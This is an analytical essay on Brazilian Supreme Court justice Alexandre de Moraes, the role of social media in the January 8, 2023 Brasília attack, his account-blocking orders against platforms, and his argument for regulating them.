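# Alexandre de Moraes on social media's role in the January 8, 2023 attacks in Brasília

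## The January 8 attack and the powers Moraes already held

On Sunday, January 8, 2023, thousands of supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace in Brasília. Bolsonaro had narrowly lost the presidency to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022, and the crowd wanted the armed forces to remove Lula, who had taken office a week before. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of the Supreme Court, ran the criminal investigations that followed. He ordered social media companies to block accounts, and he has since argued that the attack proved Brazil cannot leave those companies to regulate themselves. He had been in conflict with the companies for some years before the attack, and he already had unusual powers to use against them.

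Moraes had been security chief of the state of São Paulo and then federal justice minister before President Michel Temer appointed him to the Supreme Court in 2017. Left-wing politicians at the time called him a "coup monger" and accused him of plotting the impeachment of Lula's ally Dilma Rousseff, according to *Crusading judge tests boundaries of free speech in Brazil*, an Associated Press profile (Savarese and Goodman, 2023).

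The Supreme Court (STF) has eleven justices. It decides constitutional questions and oversees criminal cases against senior officials, so its members do work that trial judges or investigating magistrates do in many other countries. In urgent matters, the justice in charge of a case, called the rapporteur, can act alone to order a search, an arrest or the blocking of an account, and colleagues review the order afterwards. The electoral court (TSE), which shares some of its judges with the Supreme Court, runs elections and polices campaigns. Moraes presided over it from August 2022 to June 2024, so he oversaw the election that Bolsonaro lost while also directing Supreme Court investigations into Bolsonaro's supporters.

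### Two inquiries and a suspended app

The oldest of those investigations was the fake news inquiry. The court's then president, Dias Toffoli, opened it in March 2019 to investigate false stories affecting the honour and safety of the court, its members and their relatives, and he named Moraes rapporteur, according to Crítica's *Fachin decide tirar Moraes da relatoria do inquérito das fake news* (2026). Prosecutors or the police normally request an inquiry and a lottery assigns the justice, but Toffoli acted without a request or a lottery. He relied on a clause in the court's internal rules about crimes committed on its premises, which he read broadly to cover online threats. The then prosecutor-general, Raquel Dodge, tried to close the case within weeks, but Moraes refused. In June 2020 the full court upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one.

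Critics repeatedly raised the inquiry's origin. Savarese and Goodman describe a court that acted as accuser, victim and arbiter at once. The court answered that the full bench had confirmed Moraes's rulings in the inquiry on 40 occasions. That is a fair reply to the charge that he acts alone, but a weaker one to the complaint about the court's several roles, because the colleagues who confirmed the rulings were among the people the inquiry protected. Legal experts also told the two reporters that a few of his decisions, including some arrests, had not gone before the full bench. The inquiry had no fixed end and was still open in September 2026, when the court's president, Edson Fachin, removed Moraes as its rapporteur, as A Crítica reported.

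By 2020 the inquiry had reached Bolsonaro's circle. Police raided the homes of far-right activists and YouTubers, and Moraes had their social media accounts frozen. The digital militias inquiry followed in July 2021. It grew out of an earlier case about rallies for military rule, which Augusto Aras, by then the prosecutor-general and a Bolsonaro appointee, had asked the court to close. Moraes closed that case but immediately opened the new inquiry and stayed on as rapporteur. It targeted organised online networks that he suspected of attacking democratic institutions for political and financial gain.

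Moraes's first open conflict with an entire service was with Telegram, a messaging app that also hosts large public channels. Telegram had no office in Brazil and had not answered Brazilian court orders, including orders to block channels belonging to Allan dos Santos, a pro-Bolsonaro blogger who had moved to the United States. In March 2022 Moraes ordered internet providers and app stores to cut off Telegram across the country. Its founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and said the company had overlooked the court's emails. In response to the order, Telegram blocked the channels and appointed a legal representative, and Moraes lifted the suspension within days, before users had lost access.

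In October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, the electoral court gave itself a faster procedure for removing election falsehoods. Platforms had two hours to comply with a removal order, and Moraes, the court's president, could extend an order to identical copies of a post without a new case.

### The ordinary rule for platforms

Outside these special channels, Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it failed to remove the post in time after a court order. For example, if a Facebook user wrote that a shopkeeper sold stolen goods and Facebook left the post up after the shopkeeper complained, she could sue the user but generally could not claim damages from Facebook, however well founded her complaint. She first had to get a court order identifying the particular post. The law treated copyright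 separately and made an exception for intimate images published without consent, for which a notice from the victim was enough and no court order was needed.

Under Article 19, the law in force in January 2023, platforms were free to delete anything that broke their own rules. A company that left up a video urging people to storm Congress generally owed no damages for it unless it had defied a court order.

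### Camps and buses

After Lula's victory, Bolsonaro's supporters gathered outside barracks in several cities. Souza (2023), in the newspaper Correio Braziliense, describes a large camp in front of Army headquarters in Brasília's military district. A Justice Ministry report found that at least eight members of the military who had worked in Bolsonaro's presidential office took part in the camp (Oliveira, 2023, *Military officers of the Presidency were in coup acts, bolsonarist advisor arrested*). The news site Congresso em Foco (2025) later reported on police recordings in which an army lieutenant-colonel told campers to go down to Congress. By the time of that report, prosecutors had charged the officer with attempting a coup.

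Bolsonaro supporters had already turned violent on December 12, when they burned cars and buses in Brasília and tried to break into the headquarters of the Federal Police. Moraes was rapporteur of the resulting case. On January 7, the day before the attack, he ordered the area beside military sites in Belo Horizonte cleared, but the camp in Brasília remained. The federal government's lawyers, the Advocacia-Geral da União (2023), quote the Belo Horizonte order.

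Brazil's intelligence agency, Abin, counted 103 chartered buses that brought 3,875 people to Brasília between January 4 and 8, according to a confidential report of January 10 obtained by Congresso em Foco. Most came from the south and southeast, and more came from São Paulo than from any other state. Abin found that 83 individuals had hired 89 of the buses and three organisations had hired the other 14. The passenger count excludes people who came by car and those who had been living in the camp for weeks.

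### What monitoring found online

The call to go to Brasília spread on two kinds of service. On WhatsApp and Telegram, people send messages to contacts, groups and channels, and outsiders can observe only the groups that anyone may join. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Kwai (a short-video app popular in Brazil), YouTube and Twitter (now X), posts are largely public and the company's software helps determine who sees them.

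The bus invitations are best documented on messaging apps. Palver, a Brazilian firm that monitors public WhatsApp groups, found that videos and messages about bus caravans began to spread intensely from January 5. The fact-checking agency Lupa published this finding on January 10, 2023, in a report about "Ramiro Caminhoneiro" (Ramiro the truck driver), whom it described as a key figure in bringing hundreds of people to the capital. *Liberdade de expressão e segurança nacional* (Nascimento, Cardoso and Miranda, 2024) repeats Lupa's finding with the date but gives no count of messages or groups, so the scale of the invitations remains unclear.

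Some invitations were thinly coded. The Brazilian Report (2023) recounts that volunteers monitoring pro-Bolsonaro groups on WhatsApp and Telegram noticed talk of "Selma's party" in the first week of January. Selma stood for *selva*, "jungle", a Brazilian military salute. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pro-Bolsonaro rioters in Brazil plotted openly online, promising a huge ‘party’* (2023), described a map labelled "Beach Trip" sent to more than 18,000 members of a public Telegram channel called "Hunting and Fishing". Its 43 pins marked cities where people could find a bus. The accompanying text told children and the elderly to stay away and promised games that included "target shooting of police and robbers". Organisers gave their full names and contact details. The Brazilian Report adds that the invitation came with instructions for invading government buildings, and that police later arrested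 influencers, a priest and a gospel singer over it.

The fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos conducted the widest search, reported in *Against plataforms' rules, riots in Brasilia were plotted on social media*. It collected more than 13,900 posts from social networks and messaging apps over the seven days to January 8 and found dozens that called on people to "take power" or to defend the country from communism. The earliest dated from January 3, on WhatsApp and on Kwai, where one video urged viewers to stop the country and storm Congress. From January 4 the calls also appeared in Telegram groups, three of which had about 20,000 members each.

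The largest audiences were on the public feeds:

| Post | Service | Reach on January 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of January 3 calling for people to storm Congress | Kwai | over 10,000 views |
| Call for a "military revolution", viral from January 4 | several platforms | over 100,000 views |
| Most popular post, published January 6 | Facebook | 820,000 views, 48,000 shares |

Aos Fatos recorded these view counts on the Sunday of the attack, when it was under way or over, so some of the views must come from people who were following the news. The counts also don't show that watching a video led anyone to travel to Brasília. They do show that explicit calls stayed public for up to five days on services whose own rules forbade them. Kwai said it removed the videos that Sunday, after Aos Fatos contacted it.

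A later academic study had far more data but asked a different question. *Brazilian Capitol attack* (Ozawa, Lukito and colleagues, 2024) used data from Palver, a firm that employs two of its authors and monitors public WhatsApp groups. Palver was monitoring 14,480 groups in September 2022 and 19,718 at the end of January 2023. The study counted 16,238 WhatsApp messages containing the word *patriotas* ("patriots", the name Bolsonaro's supporters gave themselves) and 1.4 million tweets with the matching hashtag. It reports that volume roughly tripled after the election, but it compares two months before the vote with three months after. Per day, the tweets rose about 2.4 times and the WhatsApp messages about 1.6 times, and the number of monitored WhatsApp groups was also growing.

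The volume peaked just after big events (Lula's victory, the December riot, the attack itself), which suggests that much of it was reaction. The January peak consisted largely of false claims that left-wing infiltrators had done the damage, and of stories about the mistreatment of prisoners. Ozawa and colleagues also ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help to forecast another. Activity on Twitter forecast activity on WhatsApp two to four days ahead, but not the reverse. They take this as a sign that propaganda started on Twitter and then spread through WhatsApp, but grant that the test cannot prove causation. The same lag would appear if Twitter users responded faster to the same news.

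Aos Fatos examined 47 YouTube livestreams of the attack and found that at least 23 collected donations, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center. This was fundraising by channel owners, which differs from paid advertising, where someone pays a platform to show a post to more people.

None of these measurements can show how many people came because of something they saw online. The Los Angeles Times noted that the "Beach Trip" map also marked refineries and fuel terminals as protest sites for the same Sunday, but only a few activists turned up there. In Brasília, by contrast, committed people were already camped in the city, and there was very little to stop them.

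### The warnings and the day itself

The authorities had seen the same messages. Abin sent 33 alerts to 48 public bodies in early January. Congresso em Foco reports that the alerts from January 2 to 5 listed protests and road blockades but did not mention violence. On the afternoon of January 6, the agency passed on talk of invading Congress but expected a low turnout. The plan for January 7 to 9 by Brasília's public security department, the SSP/DF (2023), described the event as a demonstration called on social media. The department expected bus caravans from all over the country but gave no estimate of the crowd.

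At 6:23 p.m. on January 7, the head of the Federal Police, Andrei Rodrigues, signed a letter to the justice minister, Flávio Dino (Polícia Federal, *Ofício nº 5/2023/GAB/PF*, 2023). He wrote that dozens of buses had arrived and that thousands of people, some of them reportedly armed, were gathering near Army headquarters and meant to damage the ministries, Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. He asked that the buses be kept out of the city centre. The Federal District, the territory around the capital, is responsible for policing there. Its governor, Ibaneis Rocha, had just allowed demonstrations on the avenue that leads to all of those buildings.

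On Sunday police escorted the marchers from the camp towards the centre. At 1:23 p.m. the district's acting security secretary assured Rocha in a message that intelligence teams had noticed no aggression. Fighting began about an hour later. When prosecutors asked for an inquiry into the district's leaders, they cited these times and a press report that officers had left a barrier to buy coconut water. The security secretary himself, Anderson Torres, who had been Bolsonaro's justice minister, was reportedly in Florida. He denied wrongdoing.

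In a Supremo Tribunal Federal (2023) decision later that week, Moraes blamed the attack on the absence of riot police, the free entry of more than 100 buses and the failure to break up the camp. He called it a tragedy foretold, because the organisers had advertised it so openly on social networks and apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In that passage he used the online call-up as evidence against the officials, who could not claim ignorance. He had accused the governor, Rocha, of deliberately failing to act, but shelved the case against him in March 2025 at the prosecution's request. The court convicted Torres in September 2025 for his part in the wider coup plot. In *Voto em separado*, Brunini, Ramagem and other opposition members of the congressional inquiry blamed the federal side and proposed indicting Lula and Dino.

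The crowd got into all three buildings and smashed windows, furniture and works of art. At the Supreme Court someone tore a door from Moraes's office and held it up to cheers. Police retook the buildings by evening, after Lula had put the district's security under federal command. Moraes already had an inquiry into anti-democratic acts before him, so he could act that same day without waiting for a new case. He suspended Rocha for 90 days, gave the authorities 24 hours to clear the camps outside military sites, had the buses seized, and ordered platforms to block accounts that had incited or publicised the attack. The full court later ratified the measures.

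## What Moraes ordered platforms to do, and what became of the orders

Moraes issued two sets of blocking orders in the week of the attack. He dated the first set January 8 and made it public. The second set, issued on January 11, was secret and applied to better-known people.

### Seventeen accounts

In *Inquérito 4.879 Distrito Federal*, Moraes gave Facebook, TikTok and Twitter two hours to block 17 accounts: three on Facebook, nine on Instagram (which has the same owner as Facebook), two on TikTok and three on Twitter. The fine for non-compliance was 100,000 reais a day (about 20,000 dollars at the time). The companies also had to send the Supreme Court each account's subscriber data (the registration details that can help identify its owner) and preserve all of its content, which would keep the blocked posts available to investigators.

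The head of the Federal Police had asked for action on 14 of the accounts, which he said were still encouraging violence. The electoral court's disinformation advisers added the other three. Moraes also presided over that court, so those three names came from his own staff.

Moraes gave his reasons in general terms. He found strong signs of incitement, criminal association, an attempted coup and other crimes, and held that public order required urgent measures. The 18-page decision explains at some length why he was suspending the Federal District's governor, but it quotes no post from any of the 17 accounts and does not explain what each owner had done. The police and the electoral court may have documented the posts in their own reports, but a reader cannot tell from the decision.

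The federal government's lawyers had asked for much more. They wanted platforms to find and remove any content inciting the invasion of federal buildings, stop paying the channels that promoted it, and preserve identifying records for 180 days. They also wanted phone companies to preserve, for 90 days, connection records that could locate users near the invaded buildings and Army headquarters. Moraes wrote that he granted the requests before him, but none of his nine specific orders mentions phone location, payments to channels or a duty to search for inciting posts. It is unclear whether phone companies ever had to act. He turned to other sources to identify the rioters, among them street camera footage, hotel guest lists and the electoral court's civil identification data.

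Moraes gave platforms a list of whole accounts instead of particular posts. This departed from Article 19, but a general duty to look for incitement would have gone much further beyond that rule.

### The secret order of January 11

The journalist Glenn Greenwald revealed the second order. Savarese and Goodman report that it went to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter and covered people accused of inciting or supporting attacks on Brazil's democratic order. It also went to Telegram and to Rumble, a video platform popular with conservatives. The deadline and daily fine were the same as in the January 8 order, and the section for Telegram repeated the demands for subscriber data and preservation.

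This time the targets included Nikolas Ferreira and Bruno Aiub, a podcaster known as Monark. Ferreira, a 26-year-old YouTuber, had won more votes in October than any other candidate for the lower house of Congress. Days after the attack, he had falsely blamed Lula's new government for the violence.

In his January 12 decision opening the inquiry into public officials, Moraes (2023) recorded that the full court had endorsed the January 8 measures, including the account blocks. He listed the January 11 block decision separately, among the documents for the new case, and did not record an endorsement of it. His colleagues may have reviewed it later.

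Monark did not seem to know why he had lost his accounts. Rumble had ignored the order and left his channel open, according to The Rio Times. On a January 17 broadcast, he answered "Could be" when a guest asked whether he had lost the accounts for speaking kindly of the people camped outside the barracks.

Most of the other companies appear to have obeyed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the congressional inquiry into the attack that it had complied fully and on time with orders to block accounts and to preserve or hand over data. It also said that between August 2022 and January 2023 it had removed, without a court order, about two million items for incitement to violence, including calls for military intervention. This is Meta's own account, and the total does not separate posts about January 8 from the rest.

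### Twelve days of Telegram

Telegram's partial refusal produced the most detailed public record of how Moraes enforced a block. The January 11 order named five Telegram channels: one belonging to Ferreira, two to Monark, one to Paula Marisa, a teacher and media personality, and one called "Patriotas". On January 25, Moraes wrote in *Inquérito 4.923 Distrito Federal* that Telegram had blocked Monark's two channels and Marisa's, and that "Patriotas" was already offline because of an earlier electoral court order. Only Ferreira's channel stayed open. Some press summaries are unclear about this. The opening of JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines Telegram 1.2M reals* suggests that Telegram had left all five running, though the article later corrects this.

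Telegram asked Moraes to reconsider and to identify the unlawful posts by their web addresses, so that it could remove those and leave the rest of the channel up. According to press reports that Savarese and Goodman cite, the company also wrote that his orders impeded legitimate discussion and implied censorship.

Moraes first replied that, under the court's internal rules, an appeal of this kind does not suspend an order, so Telegram had to block the channel and argue afterwards. He wrote that by refusing, the company had claimed a right to judge for itself whether a court order was lawful. He also treated deliberate non-compliance as agreement with the crimes under investigation and as indirect help in continuing them.

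The fine came to 1.2 million reais, or 100,000 reais for each of the twelve days since January 13, when Telegram acknowledged receiving the order. Moraes gave the company five days to pay.

The procedural answer is strong, since few legal systems let a party ignore an order while it appeals, but it does not address Telegram's request. Moraes did not identify a post by Ferreira in the ruling or explain why removing particular posts would not have been enough. He came closest when he observed that several of the people under investigation kept repeating the same conduct, and that their posts still had effects in Brazil through workarounds that Telegram allowed.

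### The video Bolsonaro deleted

On January 10, two days after the attack, Bolsonaro shared a video on Facebook in which a prosecutor from the state of Mato Grosso questioned the 2022 election and accused the Supreme Court and the electoral court of fraud. Bolsonaro then deleted the post. In a January 13 filing, Santos (2023), a federal prosecutor, treated it as possible incitement to crime. Bolsonaro's defence later said he was under the influence of morphine when he posted the video.

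Moraes ordered the preservation of a video Bolsonaro posted on January 10, and he granted a request that Meta hand it over. The video was posted two days after the attacks, so it cannot have drawn anyone to Brasília for them and could at most help show what Bolsonaro wanted his followers to believe. Prosecutors needed a copy to use it for that purpose. According to Congresso em Foco's *PGR pede que empresa entregue vídeo de Bolsonaro após atos golpistas*, they later complained that they still did not have it and asked for a 48-hour deadline backed by a fine of 100,000 reais a day. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Meta's assurance that it had met every data request.

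In August 2023 Moraes widened the demand, ordering Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube to give prosecutors Bolsonaro's posts about elections, voting machines, the two courts and the armed forces. The platforms also had to state whether 244 suspects had followed Bolsonaro or reposted him, according to Rede Onda Digital's *Moraes determina que postagens de Bolsonaro sejam enviadas à PGR*. Unlike the blocks, this order did not restrict anyone's speech. It could also test his larger claim about social media, since he was seeking evidence of a link between Bolsonaro's posts and the people accused over the attack. But following an account is weak evidence that someone acted on its posts, particularly when the account belonged to a recent president.

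### Precaution or censorship

Brazil's constitution forbids prior censorship, which in the plainest sense means stopping someone before they publish. Moraes argued in the Telegram ruling that a block is not prior censorship, because it responds to offences already committed and tries to halt their effects during the investigation. He relied on the constitutional clause that lets courts act against a harm or the threat of one. He also wrote that nobody had forbidden the people under investigation to express themselves, on social networks or elsewhere, and that several were still doing so.

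His colleagues had accepted the core of this argument. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, the body that oversees Brazil's judges, quotes a Supreme Court ruling that blocking profiles was necessary and adequate to stop criminal activity by people who used their accounts to incite a break with democratic order. Brasil de Fato reported in 2022 that the full court also upheld his block on the profiles of the PCO, a small far-left party. That decision counts against the charge that he blocked only Bolsonaro's side.

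Whether the law allows such blocks is disputed. The libertarian magazine Reason's *The Truth About Brazil's Rumble Ban* (2025) argues that judges have no clear legal ground to bar a person from having profiles. In the Washington Brazil Office's *Debate on Freedom of Expression and the Role of Digital Platforms*, Fabio de Sa e Silva, a scholar of Brazil at the University of Oklahoma, argues that they do have a legal basis, and points out that Brazilian law limits speech to protect honour, security and fair elections in ways that the US First Amendment does not. The January 8 decision is consistent with both views. Moraes cited the articles of the criminal procedure code on precautionary measures, which require a measure to be necessary and proportionate to the crime, but he named the exact clause only for suspending the governor and none for blocking the accounts.

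A harder problem for Moraes is that blocking an account removes lawful speech along with unlawful speech, including future posts. A deputy whose account is blocked cannot use it to discuss a tax bill. If the orders had named specific posts, as Telegram asked, they would have restricted only the speech suspected of being unlawful. The obvious defence is that a court cannot list posts as fast as a determined user can write new ones, and in mid-January 2023 the authorities had reason to fear another attack.

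Moraes's later decisions weaken that defence. He restored Ferreira's accounts but kept the offending posts offline, and did the same for Senator Alan Rick after the president of Congress intervened, according to The Rio Times' *Moraes orders reactivation of Brazilian congressman Nikolas Ferreira's social networks*. His ruling of February 14, 2023, as president of the electoral court, was similar. Printed in the same official bulletin as the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria TSE Nº 92 de 15 de fevereiro de 2023* (2023), it reopened accounts on Facebook and YouTube, kept the irregular posts down and set a fine of 20,000 reais a day for repeating them or for new messages encouraging a military coup. Within weeks, then, he considered a narrower measure workable. One could reply that it worked only because a full block had come first, but he did not make that argument to Telegram.

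Some blocks lasted far longer. Itabira Online reported that Moraes fined Monark 300,000 reais for opening new accounts. Monark's lawyers objected that the court was punishing opinion in advance and that one person was acting as victim, accuser and judge. Monark denied inciting the attack. The fine is hard to reconcile with the Telegram ruling's statement that nobody had forbidden the suspects to speak on social networks, since a person barred from opening an account can speak there only if a platform defies the court or someone else lets him use theirs. Moraes conditionally lifted blocks on Monark's accounts on February 7, 2025, a little over two years after the January 11 order, which is a long time for a precautionary measure.

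Critics remembered that in April 2019 Moraes had ordered the magazine *Crusoé* and the website *O Antagonista* to take down a report about Toffoli. Brazil's bar association, journalists' groups and some of his fellow justices called the order prior censorship, and he revoked it five days later. The newspaper Gazeta do Povo puts it near the top of a list of 104 decisions it holds against him. The order was worse than the blocks of January 2023 because it targeted journalism about the court itself, but it helps explain why critics had so little trust in his assurances.

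The case for secrecy is good for some orders and poor for others. When police ask a platform to preserve a suspect's data, a warning could lead the suspect to destroy evidence elsewhere. But a blocked user learns of the block as soon as the account vanishes, so keeping the order secret after that hides only the reasons, which the user needs to appeal. The public decision of January 8 shows that Moraes could publish a block order even during the emergency.

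### Washington and X

In April 2024, the US House Judiciary Committee published dozens of previously secret orders it had obtained from X. *Brazilian Government Forced Censorship on X* (2024) lists 28 orders from Moraes with English translations, 23 more without, and 37 from the electoral court. The Republican-led committee counted over 300 accounts that Brazil wanted X and other companies to censor, including those of Bolsonaro and a sitting senator. In May, the committee's *Weaponization Committee Releases New Censorship Orders from Brazil Targeting Rumble* (2024) added an April 2024 order to X and nine orders to Rumble or companies Rumble owns.

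The Supreme Court replied that the April documents were largely the notices it sends to companies, without the reasoned decisions behind them. The court described its practice accurately, but in doing so it conceded that a company could be ordered to close an account without seeing why. Truthdig's *NYT's Bad Reporting Used by GOP to Attack Brazilian Democracy* objects that the committee judged Brazilian rulings by American law and Twitter's own policies. It says 150 Twitter accounts were affected and that many belonged to people under police investigation over January 8. Publishing the documents established the scale of the practice but not that the blocks were unlawful in Brazil, and not all of the blocks concerned the attack.

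On April 6, 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, began attacking Moraes over the blocks in a series of posts. Moraes responded the next day by ordering X not to restore any account blocked by either court. If it did, according to the order quoted by Rodrigues (2024), X would be fined 100,000 reais a day for each profile and its legal representatives in Brazil would be personally liable. He fined the company for non-compliance in June and again in August, and on August 30 ordered it to stop operating in the country, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Attack on Free Speech Abroad* (2026). He also set fines for people who reached X through a virtual private network, a service that disguises a user's location. X came back in October after paying its fines and appointing a representative. In February 2025, two years after Rumble ignored the Monark order, Moraes had it taken offline as well.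 DW's *Brazil justice orders ban of video platform Rumble* (2025) reports that the grounds included its failure to name a legal representative.

The House Judiciary Committee's 2026 report is partisan, and its argument plays down Moraes's decisions to lift blocks. Its exhibits include 22 orders in which he conditionally lifted them, 18 of them issued on February 6 and 7, 2025. The committee describes the conditions as self-censorship because users had to delete the offending post and promise not to publish anything like it again. The exhibits also include 20 demands for user data between May 2024 and July 2025, so he kept requesting information while he was reopening accounts.

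### The inquiries in 2026

In June 2026, at prosecutors' request, the Supreme Court closed its investigations into whether André Fernandes and Sílvia Waiãpi, two Bolsonaro allies elected to Congress in 2022, had incited the attack online. Closing a case without charges does not prove that the original suspicion was baseless. But because the blocks rest on suspicion alone, a user can lose an account for as long as an inquiry lasts, even if the case never reaches a trial where someone must prove that the posts were criminal.

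Secret orders also make it hard to establish who is responsible for a block. An August 2026 ruling held that Meta had not proved that a court had ordered one, which a company can do only if it has a document it can show. Platforms also close accounts under their own rules, so a user who sees only that a profile has vanished cannot tell whether to challenge the company or the judge.

The fake news inquiry closed on November 9, two months after Fachin took it from Moraes. The closure preserved the acts already carried out in the inquiry, so the people Moraes had searched, fined or blocked got no automatic remedy. It also did not affect the January 2023 orders, which Moraes had issued in Inquiry 4879. The Telegram case then moved from there to Inquiry 4923. Both inquiries are separate from the fake news inquiry, as is the digital militias inquiry, and a rapporteur who loses one case does not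 automatically lose the others.

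## His account of how social media led to the attack

In his blocking orders, Moraes accused individual users of incitement. In lectures, interviews and anniversary speeches, he also blamed the companies. At first he described social networks mainly as tools that extremists had taken over. By 2025 he was describing the companies as accomplices and attributing more of the attack to social media.

### From tools to accomplices

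At a seminar in Rio de Janeiro on March 13, 2023, Moraes argued that the law should treat platforms as communication and advertising companies instead of technology companies. According to MercoPress' *Brazil* (2023), he said they take in more advertising money than anyone else in the world. He wanted them to answer for their content, as the press does. Pontes (2023) reported that he called the existing model bankrupt at a Supreme Court hearing later that month.

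Moraes (2023) gave a longer, historical explanation on March 31, in *Brazil's Supreme Court and the Defense of Democracy*. He began with the Arab Spring, when protesters used social networks to organise against authoritarian governments. He said the far right, first in the United States, studied this success and took over the networks. In his account, it then used them to attack the press, elections and the courts, and in Brazil these attacks culminated on January 8. He mostly blamed the far right, and the rest of society for underestimating it, and placed little blame on the companies. He regretted the lack of "effective self-regulation", so he had not yet ruled out self-regulation in principle.

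By the first anniversary he was blaming the companies directly. In O Globo's *Ministro Alexandre de Moraes diz que um dos planos dos golpistas* (2024), an interview of January 4, he said the networks had failed and that without them the attack would hardly have happened on such a massive scale. Four days later he told a ceremony in Congress that extremists had "instrumentalised" the networks, meaning that organised political groups had used them as tools. He said the networks were seeking profit and "did nothing" to prevent it. Congresso em Foco's *Moraes defende regulamentação das redes sociais contra "populismo extremista"* (2024) reports that he blamed the monetisation of anti-democratic messages.

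In April 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk over blocked accounts, Moraes went as far as alleging intent, putting Musk under investigation for possible deliberate "criminal instrumentalisation" of X (quoted in Rodrigues). That investigation concerned X's defiance of his orders, but in June he made a similar charge against the whole industry. He told a legal forum in Lisbon that extremists acted with the "total connivance" of the social networks, and that the companies had accepted being used (Moraes, 2024).

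He developed the theory in the thesis that won him a full professorship at the University of São Paulo, which he published as *Democracia e redes sociais* (2025). The third chapter runs to almost 60 pages and covers the use of social networks and private messaging services against democracy. He calls the movement behind this use "new extremist digital populism", a phrase he also used in his speeches.

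Moraes made his strongest statement about causes on January 8, 2025. *Justice Moraes says platforms may remain in Brazil if they respect law* (Costa, 2025) reports that he called the spread of lies and the mass mobilisation fuelled by social networks the "primary cause" of violent acts like the attack. He was partly answering Meta's owner, Mark Zuckerberg, who had just announced plans to end fact-checking and loosen moderation. Even in this statement, the cause he named was what people did on the networks, and how much of the blame falls on the companies depends on what "fuelled" means.

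In São Paulo in August 2026, he repeated earlier criticisms of influencers. He complained that influencers who knew nothing about their subjects had larger audiences than television news, and said their followers had undergone "brainwashing". He had used that word in March 2023, and had made a similar joke in Lisbon about influencers who cover everything from the war in Ukraine to the football club Corinthians. None of the passages quoted in Gazeta do Povo's *O novo ataque de Moraes à liberdade de expressão na internet* (2026) mentions January 8.

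### The argument in steps

Moraes did not set out his case as a formal argument, but his speeches contain one:

1. Organised groups used social media to spread false claims about the election and to call people to Brasília.
2. The platforms earned money from such messages and helped them to spread.
3. The platforms could have removed the messages but did not.
4. A company that knowingly profits from unlawful content shares responsibility for it.

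He concludes that the companies share responsibility for the attack and that Brazil must regulate them.

The first step is well supported, because fact-checkers and monitoring firms found explicit calls to storm Congress and invitations to join the buses. The second step requires evidence about the companies' own systems and income, but Moraes offered little.

His main evidence in Lisbon was what companies had told him in private meetings. By his account, they said that only hate and very cute content, such as a puppy raised with a rabbit, make money. He did not name the companies or give revenue figures. The remark is about social media in general, and does not show that any platform promoted a call to go to Brasília or earned much from one.

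Moraes's most specific example of paid visibility came from election campaigns. Candidates could pay Google to show their own material to voters who had searched for a rival, until the electoral court stopped the practice. Google was selling a way to steer voters, but the candidates bought the placement openly and declared it to the electoral authorities. He gave no comparable example for January 8.

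He was also inconsistent about who controlled the algorithms that rank and recommend posts. In Lisbon he said at one point that extremist populists had prepared them to exploit people's fears, and at another that large American companies had first used them to capture consumers and then wanted political power as well. Both could be partly true, since a political group can learn to exploit a ranking system it does not control. But the companies would bear much more blame if they had favoured the extremists deliberately.

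Moraes's request for transparency about ranking rules is reasonable, but it also shows a gap in his case. Nobody can say how much the algorithms contributed in January 2023 without knowing how many views came from recommendations. Moraes had more power than most people to get this information. In August 2023 he asked platforms which suspects followed Bolsonaro, but he gave no results from that request in the O Globo interview five months later.

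The word "monetised" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to advertising beside a video, donations to its maker or paid promotion of a post. Channel owners collected donations during YouTube livestreams of the attack, but that does not show how much YouTube earned or that it left the streams up to make money.

This part of Moraes's argument applies least well to messaging apps. When O Globo asked about the platforms' influence, he said they had let people organise "Selma's party", the coded invitation that volunteers had seen on WhatsApp and Telegram. A WhatsApp group shows messages in order of arrival, and messages spread because people forward them, so a recommendation algorithm cannot explain their reach. His book does treat messaging services as mass communication, which is fair for Telegram's large public channels. The apps' limits on group size and forwarding also affect how far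 a message can travel. But a government that wanted to slow such messages would have to change those limits, because the ranking rules he discussed in Lisbon would make no difference.

### Whether the platforms did nothing

The charge that the networks did nothing is wrong if taken literally, because Meta reported about two million removals to Congress. After the attack Moraes told the companies to monitor their content, and TikTok reported removing 10,442 videos for inciting violence, terrorism and disinformation. MercoPress, citing the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, adds that only TikTok delivered such a report.

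The companies reported these totals themselves and didn't include how many people saw the posts before removal or how many similar posts stayed up. Aos Fatos found explicit calls still public on the day of the attack, so the evidence supports a weaker charge, that the platforms removed a good deal of material but left up calls that broke their own rules.

Moraes bases his argument that social media companies could have done more on how they handle child sexual abuse material. He said in Lisbon that companies had told him they removed 93% of it before it received a single like and sent the doubtful remainder to human reviewers within two hours. When he asked whether they could do the same with Nazi, racist and anti-democratic messages, he said, they answered yes, if someone gave the algorithm objective criteria.

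This is plausible for a video that openly tells people to storm Congress, but much less so for "Selma's party" or a map labelled "Beach Trip", which a filter could easily mistake for ordinary social plans. Reviewers would need to know the code, and a filter strict enough to catch every variation would also flag real parties. Moraes said that everyone knows what Nazism is, "even a Nazi", but the organisers of January 8 chose words that did not reveal their purpose.

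Another part of the same conversation supports his case better. Moraes said he had asked the companies why they didn't apply such filters, and several answered that they would do so only if all their competitors did. If his account of this private meeting is accurate, their answer is a good argument against self-regulation, whether or not the platforms caused the attack. A company that removes popular content on its own may lose users to a rival that keeps it, and a legal duty on all companies would remove that disadvantage.

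### What the companies knew

For the fourth step, Moraes compared a platform with the owner of a warehouse. The owner is not responsible if a tenant secretly sets up a cocaine laboratory there, but he becomes responsible if he finds out and responds by raising the rent by 10%. Moraes argued that a company likewise becomes responsible when it makes money from hate speech and directs its algorithms to spread it faster.

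The comparison makes responsibility depend on knowledge and profit. That is a sensible standard, but it is harder to apply to a service with millions of users, because a company may know that extremists use its service without knowing about a particular video. Moraes also made a partial concession about what the companies knew before the attack, which is the point that matters most for January 8. He said they might claim not to have known that extremists were using them, though he did not believe it, but that they could not possibly claim this afterwards.

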